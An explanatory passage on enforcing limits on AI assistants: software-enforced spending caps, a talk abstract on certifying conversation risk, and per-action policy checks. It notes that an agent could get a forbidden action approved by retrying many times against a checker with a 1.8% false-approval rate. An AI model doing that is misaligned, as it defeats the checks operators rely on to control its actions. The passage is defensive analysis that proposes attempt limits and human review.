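A developer could formalise individual limits on the assistant, such as a ban on spending more than £500 or opening medical records, and have ordinary software enforce them. These limits would hold whatever the assistant was trying to do, but it could respect both and still libel someone in an email. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (PLDI 2026), a conference talk abstract, describes methods for certifying the risk of catastrophic conversations with chatbots, though someone would still have to define what makes a conversation catastrophic.

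Checking each of the assistant's actions against a translated policy would cover more, but an agent could get a forbidden action approved by trying repeatedly. When Amazon's service required three matching translations and used a policy model that nobody had reviewed, it approved 10 of roughly 555 invalid answers, or 1.8%. If an agent proposed 50 different forbidden actions, each with an independent 1.8% chance of approval, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would be approved. The operator would need to limit the number of attempts and have a person investigate repeated refusals.
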